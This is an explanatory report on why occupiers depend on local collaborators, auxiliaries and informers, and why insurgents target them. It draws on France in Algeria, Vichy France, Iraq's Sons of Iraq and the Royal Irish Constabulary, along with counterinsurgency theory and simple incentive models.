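# Local Collaborators and Militias as an Occupier's Weak Point, from Algeria to a Hypothetical AI Ruler

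## What are collaborators and auxiliaries, and why does the population matter to an occupier?

An occupier is a power that rules a territory whose people did not choose it, as Germany did in France from 1940 and the United States did in Iraq from 2003. This report also counts colonial France in Algeria as an occupier, although French law treated Algeria as French territory. An insurgency is an armed attempt by some of the people in such a territory to drive the occupier out, and counterinsurgency is the occupier's campaign against it.

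Occupiers tend to start with overwhelming force, but they still end up depending on local people to run the ministries, patrol the streets, guard the bridges and identify insurgents. One reason is a shortage of troops. David Galula, a French officer who served in Algeria in the 1950s and later wrote a standard book on counterinsurgency, held that the counterinsurgent will never have enough troops to cover a whole country and has to work area by area. Government Executive's *Five Rules of Counterinsurgency* (2007) includes this rule.

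An occupier has good reason to distrust the people it relies on. In *Irregular auxiliaries after 1945*, Scheipers quotes a writer who, with the Indian mutiny of 1857 in mind, called Britain's colonial troops "at once the pre-eminent institution of the imperial state and its greatest threat". A century later, in Malaya, British officials gave Chinese members of the village Home Guard worse equipment than Malay members, and gave the Chinese guards more weapons only after they had proved their loyalty. In Oman, where British troops helped the Sultan fight rebels in the Dhofar region, every firqat, or tribal unit, mutinied at least once, and firqat members frequently told the enemy where they were going.

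### Who counts as a collaborator

"Collaborator" is an accusation, and it acquired most of its present stigma during the Second World War. Used descriptively, it covers any local person who helps an occupier, armed or not. *Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944* (Lemmes 2008) defines collaboration more narrowly, as cooperation that is at least partly voluntary and goes beyond finding a way to live alongside the occupying power. A clerk who stamps ration cards because somebody has to is a doubtful case under that definition but counts under the broader one. The broader definition is more useful for working out what an occupier depends on, because a ration card is just as valid when the clerk stamps it unwillingly.

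The best-known classification of collaborators comes from Stanley Hoffmann, who wrote in 1968 about wartime France. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, Hoffmann distinguished "state collaboration" from "collaborationism". In state collaboration, a government deals with the occupier out of necessity, to maintain public order and keep the economy running, which both sides want. Hoffmann's example was the Vichy government, which took charge of France after the defeat of 1940. Collaborationists help out of individual conviction, because they agree with the occupier's cause. History News Network describes a finer division by Hoffmann, in which some people had no choice but to deal with the Germans, others chose to and said it served the national interest, and others were true believers.

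These categories overlap. Lemmes stresses that state collaboration and collaborationism reinforced each other, and EHNE adds that many of the most extreme collaborators thought of themselves as patriots. Many people who invoked the national interest also had careers or businesses to protect. The occupier may not care much about these distinctions. According to EHNE, Berlin had little inclination to turn to the extremists as long as the established political and administrative elites would cooperate and maintain order. Palgrave's *The Banality of Judgment* treats the arrangement as a bargain in which local leaders comply on some issues and get autonomy and assistance on others.

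Hoffmann sorted people by why they helped. Sorting them by what they do for the occupier gives a different list, which includes many who never made a dramatic choice of side. Officials stay in their jobs. So do the old state's police, who now take orders from the occupier and, unlike the officials, carry guns and can make arrests. In both cases the occupier takes over a working institution, including its files and routines.

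Auxiliaries take more work because the occupier has to raise them. An auxiliary is a local person who bears arms for an occupier outside its regular army. The power that pays, arms or protects such a force is its patron. The tie between patron and auxiliary can be weak. Scheipers notes that France hired its Algerian auxiliaries, the harkis, by the day and restricted their access to weapons.

A local militia is an armed group drawn from a community to guard or police it, with or without a patron. *Third Actors and Civilian Agency*, a book chapter on militias in civil wars, classifies them by whether the state or the community started them and whether their members serve full-time. In Guatemala, the state set up civil patrols whose members walked the village by night and went about their ordinary business by day. In Sierra Leone, communities raised the Kamajors to protect particular villages.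 The government later co-opted them into what became a full-time army, so who founded a militia is a poor guide to who commands it a few years later.

Informers supply names and sightings and may have no other dealings with the occupier. They are most useful while their neighbours do not know they are informing. The ideological volunteers are the people Hoffmann calls collaborationists, such as Joseph Darnand, who headed a French paramilitary force called the Milice. German pressure brought him into the Vichy government in December 1943. Some people fit nowhere on the list. During the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya in the 1950s, Britain dressed captured insurgents as Mau Mau fighters and sent them into the forest to hunt their former comrades. Scheipers writes that they went because they would otherwise have been hanged.

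### Fish, water and information

An army with aircraft and artillery is usually thought to need local collaborators, such as clerks or villagers with shotguns, for information. Population-centric counterinsurgency is the theory that the side that gains the population's cooperation, above all its information, wins. Its two classic texts are Galula's *Counterinsurgency Warfare* (1964) and *Defeating Communist Insurgency* (1966) by Robert Thompson, a British official who drew on Malaya and Vietnam. Both men were responding to Mao Zedong, who had compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the water they swim in, and both wanted to separate the guerrillas from the population.

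The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Insurgents live among civilians and look like them, so the occupier's soldiers do not know whom to arrest.
2. Civilians often do know. They can tell who is a stranger, who collects money after dark and whose son has left for the hills.
3. Anyone who talks risks being killed for it, so people tell what they know only to a side that can protect them.
4. A side can protect people only where it has control, and it needs that control at night as well as by day.
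5. Information lets the side in control find its enemies and remove them. That tightens its control, and talking becomes safer still.

The first step is difficult because the occupier cannot easily tell insurgents from civilians, which is known as the identification problem. Insurgents, however, have no trouble recognising a foreign soldier in uniform. The problem also limits what force can do. Selective violence, meaning violence against people chosen for what they did, requires knowing what they did (the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas built a theory of civil-war killing around this). An occupier without that knowledge can leave a village alone or punish all of it, and collective punishment gives people who had stayed out of the fight a reason to join. The loop between control and information can also run backwards. If the garrison leaves, people stop talking, and the next patrol arrives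 without their information.

Galula turned the idea into eight steps, which *Field Manual 3-24 and the heritage of counterinsurgency theory*, an essay on the American army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual and its sources, describes in detail. Troops first drive the larger insurgent units out of an area. They then spread out to live in it, with a small detachment in each community and no barracks, since Galula thought soldiers in barracks would always look like outsiders. If a hostile rural population lived too scattered for this, he was prepared to move it, and he based that decision on how well the troops could deploy rather than how safe the villagers would be. In the third step, the soldiers get people used to complying, for instance by having them repair the streets. They wait until the fourth step to go after the insurgents' political agents, arresting large numbers of suspects and using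 them to identify the leaders. Galula wanted a separate organisation for this unpopular job, perhaps a police force created for the purpose, so that villagers would not confuse it with the people trying to win their support. The last four steps are local elections, a trial period in which the winners run things, a national party made up of those who did well, and a final military sweep.

Much of counterinsurgency consists of finding local partners. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal, Galula assumed that any population with insurgents in it contains an active minority for the cause, a neutral majority and an active minority against it. The counterinsurgent has to find the minority that favours him and use it to win over the majority. Galula thought the insurgents had first pick of causes, so the counterinsurgent would probably have to rely on secondary issues that appealed to reason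 when passions were high. According to Government Executive, the friendly minority comes forward only if it believes the counterinsurgent will win. Thompson similarly advised governments to secure their base areas first during the guerrilla phase. An article in Small Wars Journal explains that this meant a working administration and judicial system as well as territorial security.

The five steps don't require anyone to like the occupier, and writers on counterinsurgency have argued for decades about whether being liked matters. Austin Long's *On "Other War"* (2006), which surveys five decades of research at RAND, an American institute, describes two camps. The "hearts and minds" camp held that modernisation breaks old institutions before new ones are ready, and that a government wins by repairing the damage, providing security and persuading people that it works for their benefit. Their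 opponents, who drew on economics, replied that only people's behaviour mattered, so a government should reward cooperation and penalise resistance. Other RAND researchers then objected that coercion could feed an insurgency and set off an escalation that a democracy might be unable to win. Plakoudas (2014), in *Strategy in Counter Insurgency*, finds a similar split among those who put the population first, with some emphasising coercion and others relying on selective violence and targeted reforms.

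The economists' version is more hopeful for an occupier. Foreign rulers may never win much sympathy, but they can pay people and guard roads. Galula and Thompson were closer to this view than their later admirers noticed. *Field Manual 3-24 and the heritage of counterinsurgency theory* argues that both men sought practical control, while the American officers who borrowed from them sought legitimacy.

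Galula assumed a large neutral majority without ever arguing for it, and the essay on the manual connects this assumption with his faith that secular life would draw Algerians away from Islam. His own practice also does not fit the third step very well. In Algeria he got results that satisfied him by shutting suspects in ovens and threatening to incinerate them, which is a way to extract information without protecting anybody. Grégor Mathias's book *Galula in Algeria* examines the gap between the practice and the theory, and the publisher's description on Small Wars Journal refers to "serious mismatches".

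Civilians also do things that the five steps leave out, such as forming their own militias. *Third Actors and Civilian Agency* finds that communities do this where the fighting has reached a local stalemate, control of outlying areas keeps changing hands, and neither army protects them. They guard their villages themselves rather than wait to see who wins. An occupier can sometimes hire such a militia, but its members will already have their own reasons to fight.

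Still, a modest version of the theory seems hard to deny. Local people can often identify insurgents whom foreign soldiers cannot recognize by sight, but many stay quiet because they fear reprisal. An occupier can get some of this information through threats, but doing so has drawbacks.

### Three occupiers and their recruits

In Algeria, France backed the harkis, who took part in operations against the independence movement's guerrillas between 1954 and 1962. In France, Germany relied on the Vichy regime's police from 1940 to 1944, and also on the Milice from 1943. Jacobin's *How France’s Vichy Regime Became Hitler’s Willing Collaborators* (2020) recounts that the armistice split the country into an occupied north and west and a so-called free zone in the south, and that the regime began on 10 July 1940. In Iraq, the United States paid the Sons of Iraq from 2007. This guard programme grew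 out of the Awakening, or Sahwa, a revolt of Sunni tribes against al-Qaeda in Iraq that began in 2006.

The claim to test is that local recruits are what an occupier most needs and can least protect. If the theory is roughly right, recruits let an occupier get around the identification problem because they know the local people by sight. But while a foreign soldier goes back to a guarded post at night, a part-time militiaman is more likely to live in his own house, often with limited access to weapons. Scheipers found that colonial governments often left such men in remote villages with few arms and little or no military support, partly because they doubted the men's loyalty.

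Either half of the claim could be wrong. Scheipers thinks the main purpose of these forces after 1945 was political, to show that some of the population supported the government, and that this explains their poor weapons better than suspicion does. If so, losing them would damage an occupier's standing more than its intelligence gathering. An occupier with enough soldiers to put a detachment in every village, as Galula prescribed, might protect its recruits fairly well. Even where local forces collapse just before the occupier leaves, the timing is weak evidence that the collapse caused the departure, because people who can see that their patron is losing have good reason to desert it.

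## Why do occupiers recruit local people?

Guarding a population takes a lot of people. A fairly small mobile force can chase guerrillas in the hills, but staffing checkpoints, watching bridges and staying in villages overnight takes more people as the number of inhabitants grows. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, RAND analyst Quinlivan (1995) therefore compared past operations by their number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. The ratios ranged from about the level of ordinary American policing (2.3 officers per 1,000) to roughly 20.

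| Operation | Soldiers and police | Population | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission in Cambodia | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| India in Punjab | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| United States in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Britain in Malaya, 1952 | over 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Britain in Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

Quinlivan called these cases suggestive rather than definitive, and the forces in them did not always win. His article does not set 20 per 1,000 as a minimum, though the number later became a rule. In a 2003 passage that OxBlog (2003) reproduced, he applied 20 per 1,000 to Iraq's population of nearly 25 million and got 500,000 foreign troops, more than three times the number then in the country. Sustaining that force on a 24-month rotation would have taken a pool of 2.5 million troops. He thought this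 clearly impossible and concluded that Iraq needed its own security forces quickly. The American counterinsurgency manual, *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* (2006), gives a range of 20 to 25 per 1,000 and describes 20 as "often considered the minimum", but warns that any fixed ratio depends heavily on the situation.

Iraq had about 27 million people in 2007, so the rule of 20 personnel per 1,000 people meant a force of 540,000. The United States had roughly 170,000 troops in Iraq at the height of that year's surge, less than a third of that number.

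The manual counts local soldiers and police towards the ratio, so Iraqis could fill the gap. Local people had also filled it in Malaya, one of the two cases in which Quinlivan found a ratio of 20 per 1,000. About 71,000 of Britain's 111,000 full-time personnel there were police and special constables, most of them local. The regular troops, some of whom were Malay, numbered only about 7 per 1,000. Quinlivan's total also leaves out a Home Guard of 210,000, many of whom were unarmed or inactive at any given time. An occupier that uses Malaya as its benchmark is therefore assuming that local people will make up much of its force.

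The rule has weak foundations. McGrath examined seven military operations in *Troop Density*, and the book's foreword says that the usual figure rests on "questionable assumptions". Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, tested the rule on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War (2011). He found that denser forces did somewhat better, but he found no support for a threshold at 20 per 1,000. In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, Woodford (2016) similarly reports that recent studies generally find that larger forces tend to do better, though the wider debate remains unresolved. So the United States was not bound to fail in Iraq with a force smaller than 540,000.

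But an occupier can be short of people even if there is no threshold. If extra people help at all and the occupier cannot send more of its own, it has to recruit them locally. Germany was short of people in France too, and left much of the policing to the French.

### Robinson's mediators

In a 1972 essay on the non-European foundations of European imperialism, the historian Ronald Robinson argued that the form and length of colonial rule depended at least as much on the local people who worked with it as on what Europeans wanted and could do. Historians had mostly explained empires by the European side alone. Europeans arrived with few officials and a limited willingness to pay, so they governed through mediators such as chiefs, landlords and merchants, who already had authority over others.

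In Robinson's account, a mediator has to keep two bargains at once. He delivers taxes, labour or quiet to the Europeans in return for backing, wealth or office. He also has to satisfy his own society well enough that people go on obeying him. If the Europeans demand too much, his people stop obeying him and he is no longer useful to the Europeans. Robinson thought colonial rulers left, or had to leave, when they ran out of people willing and able to mediate.

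Robinson's account explains how so few Europeans could rule so many people, which superior weapons only partly explain. It is harder to test as an account of why empires ended, because collaborators also desert an empire that is already falling. The mediators Robinson described were mostly political figures, and an occupier that lost the chiefs might still be able to hire riflemen.

### What local people know

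An article on the U.S. Army's website reports that the larger the share of a force that comes from the host nation, the smaller the whole force needs to be. This suggests that a local recruit can be more useful than a foreign soldier. The usual explanation is that local recruits know things that additional foreign soldiers would not, such as who lives in which house.

The best-known evidence comes from Russia's second war against Chechen separatists, which began in 1999. Russian soldiers and pro-Russian Chechen units both swept villages, sealing them off and searching for insurgents. Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, compared insurgent attacks after the two kinds of sweep between 2000 and 2005. Commanders might have sent the Chechens to quieter places, so he matched villages that Chechen units swept with similar villages that only Russians swept. Attacks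 fell by about 40% after the Chechen sweeps relative to the Russian ones.

That is a large difference, but it doesn't measure the value of knowledge alone. According to Good Authority, a political science site, Lyall found that Chechen soldiers had two advantages from their ties to other Chechens. They could identify insurgents among the villagers, and they could make credible threats, which typically involved kidnapping and torturing a suspect's relatives. A soldier who knows the family can make such a threat more convincingly than a stranger can, and these results don't show how well the Chechens would have done without the threats.

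There are other reasons to be careful about applying the 40% elsewhere. Matching accounts only for differences between villages that researchers can record. The best-known Chechen units, the Vostok and Zapad battalions, were combat troops who carried out sweeps with several hundred men over three to five days, unlike a farmer guarding his own road with a shotgun. The result also comes from a single war, in which kinship ties were strong and the patron tolerated kidnapping.

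*Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing*, a study in the Journal of Politics, used a survey experiment with 2,700 people in 100 Afghan villages to examine attitudes to a programme in which the NATO-led force recruited local informants. People tended to favour cooperating with members of their own ethnic group, and ethnicity also affected whether they expected retaliation. The pattern was strongest among Tajiks. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show who would have passed on a name. The results still suggest that an occupier needs recruits from the same ethnic group as the people whose information it wants, since other locals may hear little more than a foreigner would.

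*Irregular Forces in Counterinsurgency Operations* (Rieper, 2010), an American officer's study of militias in Malaya, Vietnam and Iraq, proposes that militias work best close to where their members live. There, they know the ground and the people, and can protect their own families. Moving them to wherever the fighting is worst would lose much of the benefit of recruiting them.

### Do governments with civilian forces win more often?

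In *Civilian Defense Forces, Tribal Groups, and Counterinsurgency Outcomes*, Peić (2013) analysed two data sets of insurgencies that ended between 1945 and 2006. He found that governments with civilian defence forces, by which he means lightly armed self-defence units they recruit from civilians, were 53% more likely to win.

One of his examples is Turkey's war against the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, a Kurdish separatist movement. From the late 1980s the Turkish government gave some Kurdish villagers light weapons and a small stipend to patrol their areas and report on the insurgents. By 1990 there were nearly 70,000 of these village guards. The PKK collapsed rapidly after Turkey captured its leader in 1999, and many writers give the guards part of the credit. But Turkey had also displaced hundreds of thousands of Kurdish peasants and created small mobile units that could respond quickly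 to sightings, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone how much the guards contributed.

Comparing many wars helps with that problem, but governments choose whether to arm civilians, and that choice may bias the comparison. If they arm civilians mainly where the population already tends to support them, that support may explain both the militias and the victories. The bias could also run the other way. Turkey turned to the village guards after conventional operations had failed, and if desperate governments are the ones that raise militias, the 53% figure would understate how much the militias help.

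Peić tests for selection, partly by looking at when governments raised their forces, but his own theory makes one form of it hard to dismiss. He argues that some governments don't use civilian forces, despite their usefulness, because they fear the recruits will defect to the rebels. If so, the governments that do arm civilians will tend to be the ones that can trust them, and those governments probably had better prospects to begin with.

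Peić's result also covers governments in general, many of which, like Turkey's, were fighting rebels inside their own borders. A foreign occupier may find fewer people it can safely arm. The finding is decent evidence that civilian forces are often associated with victory, but much weaker evidence that an unpopular occupier could improve its chances by 53% by arming local people.

### Cost, casualties and deniability

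Local forces are cheap, at least from month to month. Turkey's village guards needed only light weapons and a stipend, and they freed regular soldiers for offensive operations. A foreign soldier also needs transport, supplies and a replacement. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of an army is deployed on six-month tours, each soldier gets only a year between tours to spend time with his family and retrain for ordinary warfare. Village guards don't need to be rotated because they serve where they live.

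Some of the cost comes later. Rieper warns that militiamen who have risked their own and their families' lives will expect jobs or compensation when the fighting ends, and that a patron who disappoints them may lose their loyalty. The patron can leave this out of the initial budget. An American officer who hired a Son of Iraq to stand at a checkpoint did not have to decide what the man would be doing ten years later.

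Occupiers also recruit local people to reduce casualties among their own soldiers, though governments seldom admit this. When one of those soldiers dies, the government at home has to consider the anger of his family and neighbours, who may be voters. An auxiliary's family usually has no such influence, which makes auxiliaries attractive for dangerous work and gives the occupier less reason to protect them.

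Peić suggests that democracies have another reason to use militias. They find it politically harder to use methods such as mass killing or moving whole populations, so a militia may be one of their few effective options.

Deniability, the ability to claim that somebody else did it, works badly in practice. The political scientist Yelena Biberman did fieldwork in Kashmir, where India used former rebels to kill insurgents and their sympathisers. She reports in Sustainable Security's *When the Strong Weaponize the Weak* that local people quickly found out about these men's links to the government, and so did people abroad. Rieper also warns American commanders that victims and foreign governments may hold the United States responsible for a militia's crimes.

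Deniability also conflicts with using auxiliaries as proof of popular support, which Scheipers considers their main purpose after 1945. To provide that proof, a government has to publicize the auxiliaries' loyalty, which makes it difficult to deny its ties to them.

### Dividing the opposition

Every man who joins the occupier is one the insurgents cannot recruit, and he may bring a family or a tribe with him. France recruited on this basis in Indochina, where it fought the communist-led Viet Minh from 1946 to 1954. Scheipers describes how France enlisted the private armies of religious sects and a criminal network, and later raised new units among the local population. These units carried out sabotage, but their more important task was to build cooperation against the Viet Minh. Pierre Dabezies, a junior officer involved, recalled that recruits were often chosen "more for their roots than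 for their skills".

Dividing people is easier where they are already divided. In the mountains of Jammu, next to the Kashmir valley, India armed village defence committees made up mostly of Hindus, with some Sikhs. Biberman reports that this led to communal violence, looting, abduction and rape. Officially, there were 6,000 volunteers, but a Kashmiri journalist she interviewed thought the number was closer to 23,000. India's Supreme Court, considering a similar policy in the state of Chhattisgarh, compared it to sowing "suicide pills that could divide and destroy society".

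When an occupier recruits from some local groups, it arms them in their feuds with others and gives the groups it left out another reason to support the insurgents. An occupier that plans to leave soon may not care much about these problems, but one that wants to rule for decades has to live with them.

### Why hired help is hard to control

All these advantages come with a principal-agent problem. It is hard to get a hired agent to do what the employer, or principal, wants when the employer cannot see everything the agent does. Here the principal is the occupier and the agent is the policeman, militiaman or chief. The occupier hires him because he knows things it does not, so it cannot easily check his work.

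A militiaman can skip a patrol and report that it was quiet. He can falsely name his creditor as an insurgent and let the occupier's soldiers deal with the man. He can sell information to the other side. In Oman, firqat tribesmen gave away their own movements. If his pay depends on a threat, he has reason to exaggerate it, or to leave a few insurgents alone so that his job continues. Turkey's village guards were reported to have committed extortion, drug trafficking and murder for personal reasons, often under cover of fighting the PKK.

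Paying for quiet instead of for danger removes the reason to exaggerate. Gerard Padró i Miquel and Pierre Yared, two economists, analysed an arrangement of this kind in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012). In their model a government relies on a local agent to prevent disturbances, such as riots or attacks. The agent can make them less likely by working at it, but some happen anyway, and the government sees only whether there was a disturbance. Stripped down to one period, the agent will make the effort only if

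(p − q) × L ≥ c

where p is the chance of a disturbance if he does nothing, q is the lower chance if he works, L is how much worse off he will be after a disturbance than after a period of calm, and c is what the work costs him in effort and danger.

Suppose that insurgents attack a road in half of all months if the militia stays at home and in a fifth of months if it patrols. Suppose also that the men would want $30 a month to patrol, because it is unpleasant and dangerous. They will patrol only if (0.5 − 0.2) × L is at least $30, where L is the amount they lose if an attack happens, so L has to be at least $100. The patron could, for example, pay a bonus of $100 for every month without an attack.

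Even a militia that patrols every night will then lose its bonus in one month out of five. The patron cannot forgive every attack that follows an honest-looking report, because L would then fall to zero and the men would have no reason to patrol. In the full model, the government can also intervene with force, which hurts both sides. It cannot commit in advance to punish or reward, so it needs threats that it will still want to carry out when the time comes. Padró i Miquel and Yared find that the best policy for such a government includes repeated interventions, despite the harm they do. An occupier that keeps sending troops back into a district it has handed to a local strongman may therefore be following a sensible policy, even though each intervention looks like a failure.

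The model fits real militias imperfectly because it assumes that the patron can see whether there was a disturbance. A militia paid when its area is quiet has an incentive to hide attacks or make a private truce with the insurgents. Supervision helps only where the occupier has enough control to supervise. Biberman argues that governments prefer to use former rebels and other skilled fighters where they can watch them closely, because losing control of such men is dangerous. Ordinary village militias are easier to manage, but in areas that insurgents dominate they are helpless and may lose weapons and members to the insurgents. Local recruits are therefore hardest to use in the areas the occupier knows least about.

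In Peić's model, a village with a local rival has more to lose by betraying the government, because dismissal from the militia would leave it weaker than its enemies next door. The rivalry therefore increases L in the inequality without the patron having to pay more. For this reason, he expected tribal areas, where blood feuds are common, to have more civilian forces. Across 100 provinces in Turkey and the Philippines, those with substantial tribal populations had about twice as many militiamen as those with none. Tribal provinces differ from others in many ways, so this is only modest support for the theory. If the theory is right, the recruits an occupier can trust most are also the ones with the most grudges against their neighbors.

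Eli Berman and David Lake's edited book *Proxy Wars* (2019) takes the same approach to relations between powerful states and local rulers or armed groups. Its nine case studies include Denmark under German occupation. Berman and Lake conclude that local agents usually comply when the patron uses rewards and punishments that fit the agents' domestic politics. When complying becomes harder or riskier for the agent, the patron has to offer stronger incentives to get the same effort. If the two sides' goals are too far apart, no incentive the patron is willing or able to offer will work, and the patron has to do the job itself or give up on indirect control.

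Auxiliaries also have to believe that they will receive the rewards. Much of what an auxiliary stands to lose by slacking is future pay and protection, which matter little to him if he expects the occupier to leave next year. Insurgents can make the rewards too small to justify the risk, since killing a few auxiliaries makes patrolling much more dangerous for the rest.

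## Why do insurgents single out local recruits?

An occupier can replace a foreign soldier with another who has the same training, but the replacement for a policeman who has worked in one district for ten years will not know who lives there. Insurgents fear that policeman because they survive by going unrecognised, and he can identify them. Kalyvas, in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his 2006 book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. He also cites the historian Walter Laqueur, who judged that the French resistance lost more people to betrayal in its own ranks between 1942 and 1944 than to German action.

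Recruits are also easier to reach than foreign soldiers, because many live at home among the insurgents' supporters. Their families live there too, and the occupier can rarely protect all of them.

Killing a chief or a policeman also cuts the occupier off from the village that man managed on its behalf. Recruits embarrass insurgents who claim to speak for a whole nation, because they are evidence that some of the population supports the occupier. Insurgents can exclude recruits from the nation by calling them traitors, but having to kill many compatriots draws attention to the division the insurgents deny.

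An occupier relies on local agents to tell it whom to punish, and Kalyvas thinks recruiting them does much to split the population. He considers this a major reason why wars of occupation turn into civil wars.

### Denunciation and control

In Kalyvas's theory, each side uses violence mainly to stop people from helping the other. Selective violence does this better than collective punishment, but it requires the names of those who are helping. Captured documents and photographs seldom supply them in contested areas, where paid informers are expensive and easy to spot. More often the names come from ordinary civilians who denounce someone without being hired or directed to, some out of conviction and others to settle a private quarrel.

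Denouncing a neighbour is dangerous. In a small place people can often guess who talked, and the victim's relatives can take revenge by denouncing the denouncer to the other side. Kalyvas models this as a game between two villagers who support rival sides. Slightly simplified, a villager denounces his rival only if

x > t × y

where x is what the rival's death is worth to him, y is the cost of his own death, and t is the chance that the rival's family gets him killed in return. In one simulation Kalyvas sets x at 33 and y at 100, so the villager talks only if t is below about a third. Those values are arbitrary. What matters is that t depends on control, since the family can retaliate only if the other side can still operate in the village. A Greek villager told Kalyvas that he had not denounced the neighbours responsible for his uncle's death because partisans were still roaming nearby.

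Kalyvas therefore divides territory into five zones. He writes about incumbents and insurgents, and in an occupied country the incumbent is the occupier.

| Zone | Who controls it | Denunciations | Selective violence expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occupier, completely | Mostly false, so ignored | Little |
| 2 | Occupier, mostly | To the occupier | Mainly by the occupier |
| 3 | Both sides equally | Almost none | Little |
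| 4 | Insurgents, mostly | To the insurgents | Mainly by the insurgents |
| 5 | Insurgents, completely | Mostly false, so ignored | Little |

Where one side has complete control, hardly anyone risks helping the other, so there is little to report. Where control is equal, many people help both sides, but nobody dares to identify them. Kalyvas therefore predicts that the most contested villages will be fairly peaceful, and that selective killing will concentrate where one side is clearly stronger but not yet secure. This is surprising because one might expect armies to kill most where their control is most in doubt.

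The theory fits secret informers better than open recruits, because insurgents don't need anyone to denounce a policeman in uniform or a chief whom the whole village knows. They still need some control to attack such people, since they depend on the neighbours' silence afterwards. Kalyvas also takes the military balance as given. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, work towards a single model of battles and violence against civilians by combining his theory with the political scientist James Fearon's work.

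Selective violence can deter people even when it often hits the wrong ones. Kalyvas cites the historian Peter Hart, who found that very few of the IRA's victims in Ireland between 1916 and 1923 were actual informers. A 1921 British intelligence report also called the IRA's targeting inaccurate but recognised that its war on informers was highly effective. Kalyvas argues that this happens because people help the enemy in secret, so neighbours cannot tell whether a victim was guilty. If the killers have local agents and avoid blatant mistakes, most people assume that he was and become more careful themselves.

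### A recruit's decision

Consider a man deciding whether to serve in an occupier's militia for the next year. He should serve if

W > (q + r × s) × L

where

- W is what he gains by serving instead of doing the next best thing, including pay, local influence and the satisfaction of fighting for something he believes in;
- q is the chance that insurgents kill him during the year while his patron is still there;
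- r is the chance that the patron leaves that year;
- s is the chance that somebody kills him for his service after the patron leaves;
- L is what he loses if he is killed, in the same units as W.

Suppose q is 0.75%, r is 30% and s is 20%. The figure for q is roughly the share of Awakening members killed in Iraq in 2008. Whiteside (2016), in *The Islamic State and the Return of Revolutionary Warfare*, counted 677 deaths that year in a movement of 90,000. The other two values are invented. Multiplying r by s gives 6%, so the danger from abandonment is eight times the danger of being killed now. Together they come to 6.75%, so the man should serve only if W is more than 6.75% of L.

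Halving the current killings, perhaps with better guard posts, reduces the total only to about 6.4%, while halving the chance that the patron will leave reduces it to 3.75%. But the patron faces a commitment problem. Promising to stay is much easier than making the promise believable, because the recruit knows that the patron may change its mind once it no longer needs him.

Insurgents can raise this total in two ways. Killing twice as many recruits raises it to 7.5%, and convincing recruits that the patron has a 45% chance of leaving raises it to 9.75%. A campaign of killings may do both, because recruits can take each funeral as a sign that the patron is losing.

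These results depend heavily on the invented values. If s were 2%, abandonment would add only 0.6% and present killings would matter slightly more. Recruits may also pay less attention to the future than the inequality assumes. Kalyvas's model assumes people treat the current balance of control as stable, and he cites evidence that civilians underestimate how long wars will last and plan only weeks ahead. A recruit who thinks this way sets r close to zero and worries about q. I expect abandonment to matter more once the patron begins to discuss leaving.

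The inequality also describes the decision to join better than the decision to quit. A man who has served for five years cannot undo his service by resigning, and he may lose his weapon and the protection of a guarded barracks.

One man's departure can make serving more dangerous for everyone else. Suppose a district has 400 guards and the insurgents kill three a year, which gives the same q of 0.75%. If 100 guards leave and the insurgents still kill three a year, q rises to 1% and the total to 7%. A guard for whom W is 6.9% of L would have stayed in the full force, but now he leaves. With 100 guards left, q is 3%. The patron may also decide that the district isn't worth holding. If r rises from 30% to 40% when 300 guards remain, the total becomes 9%. Guards can therefore leave one after another, and each may be acting sensibly, even though all of them would have stayed if the others had.

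The process can stop if the remaining guards are those with the most to gain from serving. The patron can also gather the guards into a few strong posts, which lowers q but leaves the villages unwatched. Both happened in Ireland.

### The Royal Irish Constabulary

The Royal Irish Constabulary policed Ireland outside Dublin for the British government. Leeson's *The Black and Tans* puts its normal strength at about 10,000 men, all Irish and most of them Catholic. The force expected constables to know the sympathies and activities of the people in their areas, and its county inspectors reported monthly on political factions. Constables also collected the census and farm statistics, which took them around their districts. The historian Hughes writes in *Outcasts* that republicans regarded them as the "eyes and ears of the enemy".

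The campaign against policemen in Ireland began with shunning. *Intimidating the Crown*, a chapter of Hughes's book *Defying the IRA?*, traces the first local boycotts to 1917. In April 1919 Dáil Éireann, the republicans' parliament, made the boycott national policy. People were not to greet policemen, invite them home or let them join in games and dances. The IRA, the republicans' guerrilla army, enforced this mainly against people who dealt with the police. Between March 1920 and December 1921 officials recorded 164 threats to policemen and 513 to tradesmen and suppliers. The boycott was patchy, and many shopkeepers went on selling to the police where the IRA could not keep up the pressure.

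Attackers shot dead 412 serving policemen in Ireland between 1919 and 1921, almost 30% of whom were not doing police work at the time. (An Irish minister later gave a figure of 549, which *Taking Matters into their own hands*, by Ó Néill, points out makes sense only if it includes British reinforcements and the Ulster Special Constabulary.) Leeson reports that guerrillas killed 141 Irish constables in the year to July 1921. That is about 1.5% of the 9,500 men in the force at the start of 1920, or twice the q in the example. The true rate was probably higher because many Irishmen had left by then.

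The Royal Irish Constabulary (RIC) lost almost 1,300 men between July and September 1920. Its personnel register includes 108 Irish-born policemen who resigned between 1919 and 1921 and explicitly blamed IRA intimidation. Of these, 91 cited threats to their families or family pressure, and only 17 cited threats to themselves or their own fear. Hugh Cunniffe resigned less than a week after joining because armed men had made his father swear to bring him home. A constable could feel fairly safe in a fortified barracks, but RIC rules barred him from serving in his parents' county, so he could not protect them. *Intimidating the Crown* cautions that the men may have found it less shameful to admit fear for their mothers than for themselves.

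Even so, 63% of the men serving in 1919 were still there when Britain disbanded the force in 1922. Resigning meant a reduced pension and few prospects of other work, and a man's old neighbours might not welcome him back. David Neligan, a Dublin detective who secretly worked for the IRA, complained that nobody had tried to find jobs for men who resigned or help them return to civilian life. In the inequality, W was high because the alternative was so poor. The IRA might have persuaded more constables to leave by offering them work. It also lost informants when constables resigned, including three in Roscommon.

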